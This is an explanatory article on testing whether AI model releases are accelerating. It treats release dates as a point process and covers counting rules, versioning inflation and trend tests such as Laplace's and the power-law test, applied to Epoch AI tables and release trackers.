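# Are AI model releases speeding up? Testing release dates, benchmark records and efficiency milestones as event sequences

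## What does it mean to treat model releases as random events in time?

A model release is the moment when a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google lets people use a new AI system, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Releases come at irregular intervals, and there are now enough each year for people to chart them and argue about whether the pace is picking up. Part of the interest comes from the idea that faster releases are an early sign of AI improving itself. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) states this idea, and SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tries to check a similar remark by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. Testing such claims requires knowing how much a series of dates can show about pace. Statisticians have long approached this problem by treating dated events, such as earthquakes, phone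 calls or product launches, as points on a line and asking what kind of random process could have produced them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to general customers the next day. OpenAI released the two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on the 17th, Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on the 23rd. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running log of new language models, lists all five announcements and several smaller ones in between. Has the pace of releases risen, or does a steady pace occasionally produce a fortnight like this?

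### The vocabulary

An event sequence is a list of dated events, such as releases, within a stated observation window, which is the period the list's compiler searched. The window needs as much care as the dates because it changes the measured rate. Those five announcements come to ten a month if the window runs from 9 to 23 November, but five a month if it covers all of November and no other events qualify for the list. The shorter window is somewhat misleading because it opens on the first event and closes on the last, and a window fitted to its events in this way will nearly always make the pace look high.

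A list also needs a counting rule, which defines what counts as one release and which date it falls on. For example, Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards on Fable that let anyone use it, while Mythos goes only to approved organisations. Whoever compiles the list has to decide whether to count them as one release or two.

The cumulative count, written N(t), is the number of events up to time t. On a chart, it rises by one at each release and never falls. As SwiftAlerts points out, a rising line therefore means only that companies are still releasing models; a change of pace shows in the steepness. A gap (or inter-arrival time) is the time between one event and the next. The rate, which much of the literature calls the intensity, is the expected number of events per unit of time, and it may change over time. Because the rate is an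 expected value, analysts can't observe it directly. They estimate it from the observed count, and the estimate is less precise when the count is small.

A point process is a probability model for when events occur. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that the random event times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on form the point process, and that N(t) counts how many of them have passed by time t. Each gap is the difference between one event time and the one before.

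### The constant-rate Poisson process

Companies choose their launch dates deliberately, but "random" here means that an outsider cannot predict the dates exactly, and that each date depends on enough separate causes (such as a training run that overran, a safety test or a free week in the marketing plan) for a probability model to be a sensible description. The simplest such model is the constant-rate Poisson process. It assumes that the rate of events, λ, never changes and that events occur independently, so a release today makes another one tomorrow neither more nor less likely. It also assumes that no two events occur at the same instant. A list can meet this condition by entering OpenAI's two releases on 17 November as one event.

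Over a period of length t, the expected number of events is λt, and the probability of exactly k events is

P(N = k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

where k! stands for k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The gaps follow an exponential distribution: the probability that the wait for the next release exceeds t is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. This kind of wait has no memory. After two months of silence, the chance of a release tomorrow is what it was the morning after the last one, so under this model no release is ever overdue.

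Suppose releases on a list occur at random at an average rate of 12 a year, or one a month, and treat the months as equally long. A given month has no release with probability e^(−1), or about 0.37. It has exactly one with probability 0.37, two with probability 0.18, and three or more with probability 0.08. The probability that none of the year's twelve months has three or more releases is 0.92^12, or about 0.37. So a year has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one month busy enough to seem like news, even though the average rate hasn't changed. Few people write articles about months with no release, but the same year will have between four and five of them on average.

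The gaps between releases are just as uneven. They average a little over 30 days, but half are shorter than 21 days, about one in five is under a week, and more than one in eight is longer than two months.

The 8 per cent figure applies only to a month chosen in advance. Someone who picks out a month because it looks busy has in effect searched the whole year, and the chance of finding a month that busy somewhere in the year is higher than 8 per cent. It is higher still if they search every thirty-day stretch rather than only calendar months.

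Whether five announcements in November is unusual depends on how many the list normally includes. If a list averages 12 announcements a year, arriving at random, the chance that at least one month in a given year has five or more is about 4 per cent, which is a fair reason to look harder. For a broader list that covers more companies and averages 36 a year, the chance is 91 per cent.

### Three ways for releases to depart from a constant rate

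Real releases can break the model's assumptions in three ways that matter for claims about pace. The rate may change, the gaps may be more regular than chance would make them, or some releases may trigger others. Each row below shows eight invented release dates within one year, so the patterns can't be told apart by their annual totals.

| Pattern | Invented release dates | Gaps in days |
|---|---|---|
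| Changing rate | 20 Feb, 14 May, 30 Jul, 12 Sep, 1 Oct, 3 Nov, 19 Nov, 11 Dec | 83, 77, 44, 19, 33, 16, 22 |
| Regular gaps | 22 Jan, 9 Mar, 21 Apr, 7 Jun, 20 Jul, 4 Sep, 19 Oct, 3 Dec | 46, 43, 47, 43, 46, 45, 45 |
| Triggered events | 11 Feb, 13 Feb, 18 Feb, 2 Jun, 5 Jun, 6 Oct, 8 Oct, 15 Oct | 2, 5, 104, 3, 123, 2, 7 |

If the rate changes, events are more frequent towards one end of the window, such as two releases in the first half of the year and six in the second. People usually mean this pattern when they say that releases are speeding up.

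Regular gaps between releases suggest a schedule. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) call a process self-regulating when each event temporarily lowers the rate of further events. Their example is speeding tickets, because drivers are careful for a while after getting one. Model releases would follow a similar pattern if a company needed some weeks after each launch to prepare the next model.

With triggering, by contrast, an event raises the rate for a while, so events cluster, as aftershocks do after an earthquake. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process. Clusters are easy to mistake for a rising rate. In the last row, an observer on 15 October would see three releases within ten days, after 123 days without one, and might conclude that releases were speeding up, even though five of the year's eight releases came in the first half.

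In a constant-rate Poisson process, the variance of the monthly counts (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean) equals their mean, apart from sampling error. All three rows average 0.67 releases a month, but the variance is 0.24 for the regular row and 1.5 for the triggered one. Variance above the mean, as in the triggered row, is called overdispersion and usually occurs because events come in bursts. A strong enough change of rate also inflates the variance, so overdispersion alone does not identify its cause.

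With only eight dates, chance alone could produce any of the rows. Analysts use a significance test to judge whether a departure is larger than chance would explain. The significance level is the probability of a false alarm that the analyst accepts in advance, usually 5 per cent. The p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size.

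Suppose an analyst knows that the old rate was 12 releases a year, and the next year has 18. Although that is a 50 per cent increase, the p-value for a rise is 0.06, which just misses the customary 0.05 threshold; 19 releases would have met it. If the true rate had risen to 18 a year, a test on one year of data would detect the change only 44 per cent of the time. If it had doubled to 24, the test would detect the change 87 per cent of the time. A test that finds no acceleration can therefore miss a real one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found no acceleration on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, but warned that the analysis had little power to detect one because it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change.

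### What release dates record and what they leave out

Release dates are appealing data largely for practical reasons. They are public, because companies that want customers have to tell them what they sell, and they are known to the day. Much of the information that bears more directly on the speed of AI research, such as the number of failed experiments behind a model, stays inside the companies. Releases are also frequent, which gives statistical tests more power.

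A list of public releases misses models that a company has built but not released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release because it could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, according to Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). A small circle had access from early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The public first got a version in June, named Claude Fable 5, with cybersecurity work blocked, but US export controls ended public access three days later. The event falls in June on a list of public releases, at least two months after the capability existed. This delay can also vary between models. If a company began releasing finished models sooner, its releases would bunch for a time even if it built them no faster.

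Release dates also don't show how large an improvement is. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, came out on the same day, and each counts as one release, although by Willison's comparison Muse Ember costs one-eightieth as much for short prompts.

Analysts need a separate measure for size, and a common choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. Any one benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so the ECI combines many of them (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). It links the benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of the same ones, much as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough of them had some papers in common.

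Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope governs how sharply scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes a 90 per cent interval around each model's score.

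The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and ten points are intended to represent the same advance anywhere on the scale. The most useful property for studying pace is that the calculation doesn't use release dates, so no assumed trend over time can affect the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of the index's uses.

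The index has weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low even if it is excellent at its one job. A model's score can also change after it is published, because each new result enters a joint calculation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166 by 23 October 2026, level with the new Gemini 4 Argon. That two-point shift equals the gap between neighbouring models in Lee's ranking.

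Comparing the index with release dates separates how much models improve from how often they are released. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that those two models took the top two places among the models in November's five announcements, but an event sequence gives them the same weight as the rest. Epoch AI also warns that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster on a chart of the best score to date. For example, a company that split an eight-point improvement into four two-point releases would quadruple its release rate but finish with the same model.

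## What counts as a release, and how much does the count depend on the rule?

Epoch AI's table of models scored on the ECI lists four with a release date of 9 July 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. An analyst could reasonably count four releases that day by counting every row, two by counting each company's launch once, or none by counting only new main version numbers, such as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

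A statistical test starts from a fixed list of dates, so the counting rule has to be chosen first. An analyst who tries several rules and reports the one with the clearest trend raises the chance of a false alarm, as does searching a whole year for its busiest month.

### One model or several?

Companies usually sell language models in families that share a name and often a generation number, with size tiers that trade capability against price and speed. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. These models count as one event if we count families and three if we count tiers. Tiers can differ more than successive versions do. Sol and Luna are almost five points apart on the index, over twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

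A dated snapshot is an update that a company releases under an unchanged name, so only the date distinguishes the versions. For example, Epoch AI's table has three rows for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for March, May and June 2025. Some data sets split models further. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the identifiers for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano include both the snapshot date and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it answers. Counting identifiers could therefore record one model several times.

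Previews raise a similar problem. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and o1 (December 2024) have separate rows and are nearly seven points apart, so excluding previews would miss a large step. But where the preview and the final version are the same model, including both would count the same work twice.

Some specialised variants are easier to exclude than others. Willison logs Gemini 3.8 Live, which holds spoken conversations, and Gemini Decision 1, which only answers yes-or-no, multiple-choice and scoring questions. Few people would count either as a step in general capability. GPT-5.3 Codex is harder to exclude because, although OpenAI built it for programming, it is the only GPT-5.3 in Epoch AI's table, and in February 2026 it had the highest score of any model released by then.

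When a company publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can train the model further and publish the result, called a derivative, under a new name. Epoch AI also keeps a much larger database of AI models, in which 709 of the 3,731 entries (19 per cent) name a base model they were made from. A count that includes derivatives partly measures how many people are adapting other developers' work.

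Researchers decide what counts as a release based on what they are studying. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined how US bond yields move around 47 major releases. He counted several sizes of a model as one release, represented by the best-rated version. He also left out four Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent, because he considered their releases for English-speaking audiences more minor. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, needed to know which model people were using each day, so they treated every version separately, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Both approaches suit their purposes, but neither list was designed to measure the pace of releases.

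### Which day?

Epoch AI's table dates Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI announced it. The weights came out eleven days later, on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Moonshot AI had set that date in advance, with a countdown on its download page (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

Even the second date may not be when people could run the model themselves. At 1.56 terabytes, the model is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. On the day the files appeared, Willison found seven companies already offering to run it for customers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats access to the weights and effective use as separate events with a delay between them, and gives Kimi K3 as a case where users also need enough computing power.

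Models that stay on the developer's own servers also have ambiguous release dates. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, after agreeing to a US government request for a limited start, but Epoch AI dates the release to 9 July. Using the later date moves the release from the second quarter to the third. For GPT-5.1, the difference is only a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced the first access for ChatGPT users on 12 November 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) announced access through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, on 13 November. Epoch AI's table uses the later date.

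If every model had the same delay between announcement and access, the choice of date would hardly matter, because the gaps between releases would stay the same. A changing delay matters more because it changes those gaps. If a company announces a model every 30 days but publishes the weights 30 days after the first announcement, 27 days after the second, 24 days after the third, and so on, its weights come out every 27 days. Until the delay reaches zero, the rate of weight releases is 11 per cent higher than the rate of announcements, even though the models are the same.

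Mixing the two kinds of date in one list can create gaps that don't reflect anything a company did. Willison's entry for 27 July marks the publication of Kimi K3's weights, but his October entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro marks the opening of the API, with the weights promised by 4 November. He has no reason to be consistent about this in a blog, but anyone who turns his entries into data must use one kind of date throughout. The larger Epoch AI database has a single date field for publication, announcement or release. If its staff know only the month, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter 1 July. Those conventions are harmless in a chart of yearly totals but would produce false clusters in an analysis of gaps.

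### The same eight months under three rules

Epoch AI downloaded the data for its table on 1 September 2026, so January to August 2026 can be compared with the same months of 2025.

| Counting rule | Jan–Aug 2025 | Jan–Aug 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | 43 | 58 | 1.35 |
| One per developer per day | 34 | 51 | 1.50 |
| New main version numbers only | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |

*Own calculation from Epoch AI's table.*

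Depending on the rule, releases rose by 35 per cent, rose by 50 per cent or fell by 40 per cent.

For the last row, an event is the first time a product line already in the table moves to a higher whole number. In 2025 these were OpenAI's o3, o4 and GPT-5, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, Claude 4, Gemma 3, Llama 4, Mistral 3 and Qwen3. In 2026 they were Claude 5, Gemma 4, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra of June 2026 doesn't qualify because the table already has a Nemotron-4 from 2024. Including product lines that are new to the table changes the counts to 14 for 2025 and 9 for 2026, which is still a fall. These counts are too small to show that big steps are becoming rarer, but new main numbers alone gave no reason to think that releases were speeding up.

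The ratio is higher for developer-days than for rows because developers bundled their models more in 2025. An average launch day had 1.26 rows in 2025 and 1.14 in 2026. So part of the 50 per cent rise comes from companies spreading models over more days. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5 with its mini and nano versions on one day in August 2025, but released GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano twelve days after GPT-5.4.

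Small decisions affect the result at this scale. The table dates Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 5 April 2025 and Llama 4 Maverick to 6 April, so they count as two developer-days. Merging them raises the ratio from 1.50 to 1.55. The choice of companies matters more. Excluding the four developers that Björkegren left out reduces the rise in rows from 35 to 14 per cent.

### Versioning inflation

The fall in main version numbers and the rise in rows both partly reflect a change in how companies name their models. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI often revised a model without renaming it. Epoch AI's table lists versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024. Anthropic did the same in October 2024, when it released a second Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

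OpenAI stated a different policy with GPT-5.1, saying that the number marked a meaningful improvement within the GPT-5 generation and that later upgrades to GPT-5 would follow the same pattern. Eight months later it had reached GPT-5.6. Other companies made similar moves. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same name in 2025, but its Flash models went from 3.5 to 3.6 to 3.7 between May and August 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 between February and May. By October, Willison was remarking that Meta put out a new model every month.

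OpenAI also introduced named tiers with GPT-5.6. It said that the number would identify the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna would be lasting tiers that could each advance at their own pace. By 26 October 2026, its range was GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. A company that updates four tiers separately can have up to four times as many occasions for an announcement as one that updates them together.

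A new version number is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept the same number, scored 4.3 points higher than the first, with a wide margin of error. Techzine, a technology news site, calls naming conventions subjective but argues that the step from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 deserved a new main number.

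The effect on a count of releases is simple to write down:

observed rate = share of updates given a public name × rate of updates

Suppose a company finishes 24 updates a year and gives one in four a public name. Outsiders see six releases. If the company starts naming one in two, they see twelve, so the observed rate doubles although the company does no extra work. This effect is called versioning inflation. Conversely, a company that makes more of its updates silently will seem to slow down.

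A better test on the same dates wouldn't solve this. If updates follow a constant-rate Poisson process and each one independently has the same chance of getting a name, the named releases also follow a Poisson process, whose rate is the update rate multiplied by that chance. A test would correctly show that the rate of named releases had doubled, but not which factor was responsible, because the dates contain no information about unnamed updates.

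Epoch AI's table allows a partial check because it gives dated snapshots their own rows. In the first eight months of 2025, seven rows repeat an earlier model's name and differ only in date, compared with one in the same months of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Counting only new names gives 36 releases in the first period and 57 in the second, a ratio of 1.58, compared with 1.35 when all rows are counted (own calculation). In the formula, the share of listed updates with a new name rose from 84 to 98 per cent, which multiplies the ratio by 1.17.

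That figure covers only updates that companies disclosed and Epoch AI scored. The true shares must be lower in both years, since companies can also change a model without telling anyone. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they now do this more or less often than before.

### What the lists leave out

The table includes only models with enough data. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score, and the organisation concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. In a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its staff describe coverage of smaller models as "spottier". The number of rows therefore depends on how much testing people do as well as on how many models companies release. If testing becomes cheaper or more popular, more minor models qualify, and the number of rows grows faster than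 the number of releases.

Delay in adding models has the opposite effect. According to *Inclusion*, which sets out the rules for Epoch AI's larger database, Epoch aims to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones may take months, so the latest period in such a list is always incomplete. The ECI table downloaded on 1 September 2026 has five rows for August, the last dated the 13th. Willison's log for that month has at least four more models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and Tencent's Hy4 Preview. Adding them by hand to the 2026 count would raise the ratio for rows from 1.35 to 1.44, but the comparison would be unfair unless someone searched August 2025 just as hard.

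Over longer periods the bias towards recent models is much larger. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after, and Epoch AI calls the earlier coverage sparse. For related models, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that took the most computation to train, so the database will miss some of the small tiers that have their own rows in the ECI table. Epoch AI's two lists can therefore show different trends for the same companies.

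The criteria can also change partway through a series. An earlier *Epoch Database Guide* treated a model as notable if it had over 1,000 citations; the threshold is now 5,000. Citations take years to build up, so a citation rule favours older models, and a stricter one favours them more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in July 2025 the documentation widened from notable models to all models in the database. Only 30 per cent of entries count as notable, so an analyst who compared an old count of notable models with a new count of all models would find a surge caused by the change of list.

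### A rule to fix in advance

A workable rule for measuring pace has to be insensitive to names, and it has to be specific enough for two people to produce the same list. One version would be:

1. Name the developers before the observation window opens, and list newcomers separately.
2. Count language models that accept open-ended instructions, including coding models. Leave out speech models, models that only give fixed types of answer, and derivatives of another developer's weights.
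3. Count an update if the developer identifies it publicly by a name, a number or a date.
4. Use the first day on which any member of the public could use the model, whether free or paid. Ignore previews for selected partners, and don't count a model again when its weights come out.
5. Treat everything that one developer releases within seven days as a single event on the first of those days.
6. Close the list for each year six months after the year ends, so that late additions have the same time to arrive.

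The third point removes most of the inflation caused by turning snapshots into numbered versions, but it still misses silent updates. The seven-day window in the fifth point is a judgement. It groups the two Llama 4 models together, and likewise OpenAI's launches of 14 and 16 April 2025, but separates GPT-5.4 from its smaller versions. Three days or two weeks would also be defensible, as long as the analyst chooses before looking at the result.

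The weekly grouping alone turns Epoch AI's rows into 31 events for January to August 2025 and 50 for the same months of 2026, a ratio of 1.61 (own calculation). That is higher than the ratio for either rows or developer-days. Anyone who adopts the rule now can already see this result, so the first fair test of the rule would be on releases from 1 January 2027.

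## How do you test whether the rate has risen?

A constant-rate Poisson process rarely produces the same number of releases two years running, so a higher count in the later year isn't enough to show a higher rate. The tests below calculate how often an unchanged rate would produce a rise at least as large as the one observed. They differ mainly in the kind of rise they detect best.

### Comparing two periods

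The simplest test needs the number of events in each of two periods and the lengths of those periods. In a constant-rate process with a given total number of events, each event falls in the later period independently, with a probability equal to that period's share of the time. The later count therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

Suppose a list has k₁ releases in the first t₁ days and k₂ in the next t₂ days. Write n for the total and s for the later share of the time, t₂ / (t₁ + t₂). The p-value for a rise is

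P(later count ≥ k₂) = Σ C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j), summed from j = k₂ to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j events from n. The unknown rate doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so nobody has to estimate it. With more than about twenty events, a z-score gives nearly the same answer:

z = (k₂ − ns) / √(ns(1 − s))

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the later count lies above its expected value. A z-score of 1.64 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 for a rise.

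Przyborowski and Wilenski proposed this conditional test in 1940. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) repeats their example about a buyer of clover seed. A 100-gram sample taken before shipping contains no seeds of dodder, a weed, and a sample taken on arrival contains three. In a two-sided test, which allows for a fall as well as a rise, the p-value is 0.25, so even three seeds against none is weak evidence of a change.

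The test allows for uncertainty in the earlier rate as well as the later one. A count of 18 has a p-value of 0.06 if the earlier rate is known to be 12 releases a year, but 0.18 if the 12 is only one year's count.

The test is also cautious, because counts are whole numbers and its false-alarm rate usually has to be set below 5 per cent rather than exactly at it. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose an alternative that needs more computation but has a false-alarm rate closer to 5 per cent. It reduces the p-value for the clover seed from 0.25 to 0.09. For lists with dozens of releases in each period, the two tests give similar answers, and the older one is easier to check.

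A p-value doesn't measure how much the rate rose. For that, analysts report the rate ratio, (k₂ / t₂) ÷ (k₁ / t₁), with a confidence interval. The standard method finds an exact interval for the probability that a release falls in the later period, then converts each end, p, into a ratio with the formula

rate ratio = p / (1 − p) × t₁ / t₂

If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no change at that level of confidence.

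Whether a rise is statistically significant can depend on how the same releases are counted. Epoch AI's table shows a rise from the first eight months of 2025 to the same months of 2026. The p-value for that rise is 0.08 when every row counts, 0.04 with one release per developer per day, and 0.02 with each developer's releases grouped within seven days (own calculations). Only the last two are below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

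### Two trackers that disagree

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is an automatically generated report on a public list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker. The list covers ten companies and contains 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 55 in 2026 up to 31 July. The title compares 2023 with 2025, and the annual count quadrupled between those years. At its pace through July, 2026 would end with about 94 releases.

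Keenable warns that the part-year total isn't comparable with a full year's. The conditional test can compare unequal periods without extrapolation because s depends on their lengths.

*Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) used another catalogue and found no trend in recent months. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Segreto counts only the main models of seven companies, which gives 8, 12, 24 and 23 releases in those periods. His list starts on 14 March 2023 and ends on 16 July 2026, so the first period has 293 days and the last, which he calls the first half of 2026, has 197.

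| List and comparison | Releases | Days | Rate ratio (95% interval) | z | p for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, 2023 to 2024 | 21, 55 | 365, 366 | 2.61 (1.55 to 4.55) | 3.9 | under 0.001 |
| Ten companies, 2024 to 2025 | 55, 84 | 366, 365 | 1.53 (1.08 to 2.19) | 2.5 | 0.008 |
| Ten companies, 2025 to 2026 | 84, 55 | 365, 212 | 1.13 (0.79 to 1.60) | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Seven companies, 2023 to 2024 | 8, 12 | 293, 366 | 1.20 (0.45 to 3.39) | 0.4 | 0.43 |
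| Seven companies, 2024 to 2025 | 12, 24 | 366, 365 | 2.01 (0.96 to 4.41) | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| Seven companies, 2025 to 2026 | 24, 23 | 365, 197 | 1.78 (0.96 to 3.28) | 2.0 | 0.03 |

*Own calculation from the counts that Keenable and Segreto report.*

On the ten-company list, the rate more than doubled in 2024, grew by half in 2025 and rose by only 13 per cent in 2026, an increase that chance could easily explain. On the seven-company list, the rate barely changed in 2024, then rose by 100 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in 2026. The last two rows have p-values below 0.05 but intervals that include 1, because the p-value tests only for a rise, whereas the interval allows for error in both directions.

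The result also depends on when the window starts and ends. If the 23 releases had really come in the first 181 days of 2026, z for the last row would be 2.3 rather than 2.0. The seven-company list starts on the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude. Starting a window on a release makes the first period look slightly busier than it was, so the true rise from 2023 to 2024 may be a little larger than the table suggests.

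The two lists disagree less than they seem to. Their intervals for 2026 both include every ratio from 0.96 to 1.60. If the lists were independent samples, the difference between their ratios would have a z-score of only 1.3. That figure is rough because the lists share many releases, but we don't need a special explanation for why only one list shows a slowdown.

All of these p-values assume that releases occur independently, and they would be too small if releases came in bursts. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a page in a commercial model catalogue, gives monthly counts ranging from 10 to 59 between December 2025 and October 2026. Their variance is about seven times their mean, so they are strongly overdispersed. If the ten-company list were that uneven, its z of 2.5 for 2025 would shrink to about 0.9. The catalogue includes many small models and is probably burstier than a list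 of main releases, but correcting for bursts and seasons can change a test's result.

### Laplace's test uses the average date

Laplace's trend test checks whether the average release date is later than the middle of the period studied. It uses every release date, whereas comparing yearly totals discards the dates within each year. Cox and Lewis describe the test in their 1966 book on series of events, although the idea is much older.

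Under a constant rate, the dates of a known number of events are spread evenly over the window. As a fraction of the window, each date has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. If the window lasts T days and the n releases come on average m days after it opens, the test statistic is

z = (m / T − 1/2) × √(12n)

A positive value means that releases lean towards the end. The normal approximation is already good with about ten events.

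The eight invented dates that illustrated a changing rate have an average of day 237.5 out of 365, or 0.65 of the way through. Multiplying the excess of 0.15 over the midpoint by √96 gives a z of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.07. The pattern is easy to see, but eight dates aren't enough for the test to rule out chance.

The eight clustered dates, which included three releases between 6 and 15 October, give a z of −0.6 over the full year. Ending the window on 15 October gives +0.6 for the same dates. Neither value is close to significant, but the sign changes because the second window ends on an event. Leaving out the event that set the end of the window corrects this and brings z to almost exactly zero.

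### Two models of a rising rate

Laplace's test can indicate whether the rate has risen, but not how it rose. To describe the rise, analysts fit a model in which the rate is a function of time. The two common models are based on different assumptions about how growth continues.

The log-linear model is

λ(t) = e^(a + bt)

The logarithm of the rate is a straight line when plotted against t, so the rate grows by the same percentage every year. If t is in years, the annual growth is e^b − 1. When b is zero, the rate is constant.

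The power-law process comes from reliability engineering, where Crow and others used it to study how often a machine fails while its makers improve it. Its expected count and rate are

expected count by time t = (t / θ)^β and λ(t) = (β / θ) × (t / θ)^(β − 1)

Here θ sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The rate falls if β is below 1, is constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. When β is 2, the rate is proportional to the time since the start, so it doubles during the second year, grows by 50 per cent during the third and by 33 per cent during the fourth. A power law can therefore describe a rate that keeps rising while its percentage growth slows.

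The best estimate of β is n divided by the sum of ln(T / tᵢ), where tᵢ is the time of event i and T is the length of the window. If the rate is constant, twice that sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, so an unusually small value is evidence of a rise. For the eight invented dates, the estimate of β is 1.8 and the p-value is 0.09, which is slightly weaker evidence than Laplace's test gives.

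The likelihood-ratio test works for either model. The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. For a list of exact dates, its logarithm is

ln L = Σ ln λ(tᵢ) − (expected number of events in the window)

The analyst maximises ln L for the changing-rate model and for a constant rate, then doubles the difference between the two maximum values. If the rate was constant, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the changing-rate model has one more parameter. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level when the analyst is testing for either a rise or a fall.

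### Which test finds which rise?

*Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process* (Bain, Engelhardt and Wright, 1983) compared six tests on simulated events. Laplace's test did best when the rate grew by a steady percentage. In one simulated case, where the rate rose elevenfold over a window with ten expected events, Laplace's test detected the rise 66 per cent of the time and the power-law test 61 per cent.

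The power-law test did better than Laplace's test when growth eased off. With 20 expected events and a rate proportional to elapsed time, it detected the rise 90 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for Laplace's test. With a slower, logarithmic rise, it detected the rise 53 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent. Bain and colleagues recommended the power-law test overall because it was never far behind the best test and was clearly ahead for slow rises.

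Their simulations didn't include a sudden step from one constant rate to another. If the date of the step is known in advance, the conditional test is the natural choice because it compares the rates before and after that date.

*Duane plots*, a page in the online engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, includes an example that shows how much the tests' results can differ. A prototype failed ten times in 1,500 hours, at hours 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478. The power-law test gives a p-value of 0.011 for a falling failure rate, but Laplace's test on the same times gives 0.09 (own calculation). The results differ because three failures came in the first 43 hours, and the logarithm in the power-law test gives very early events great weight.

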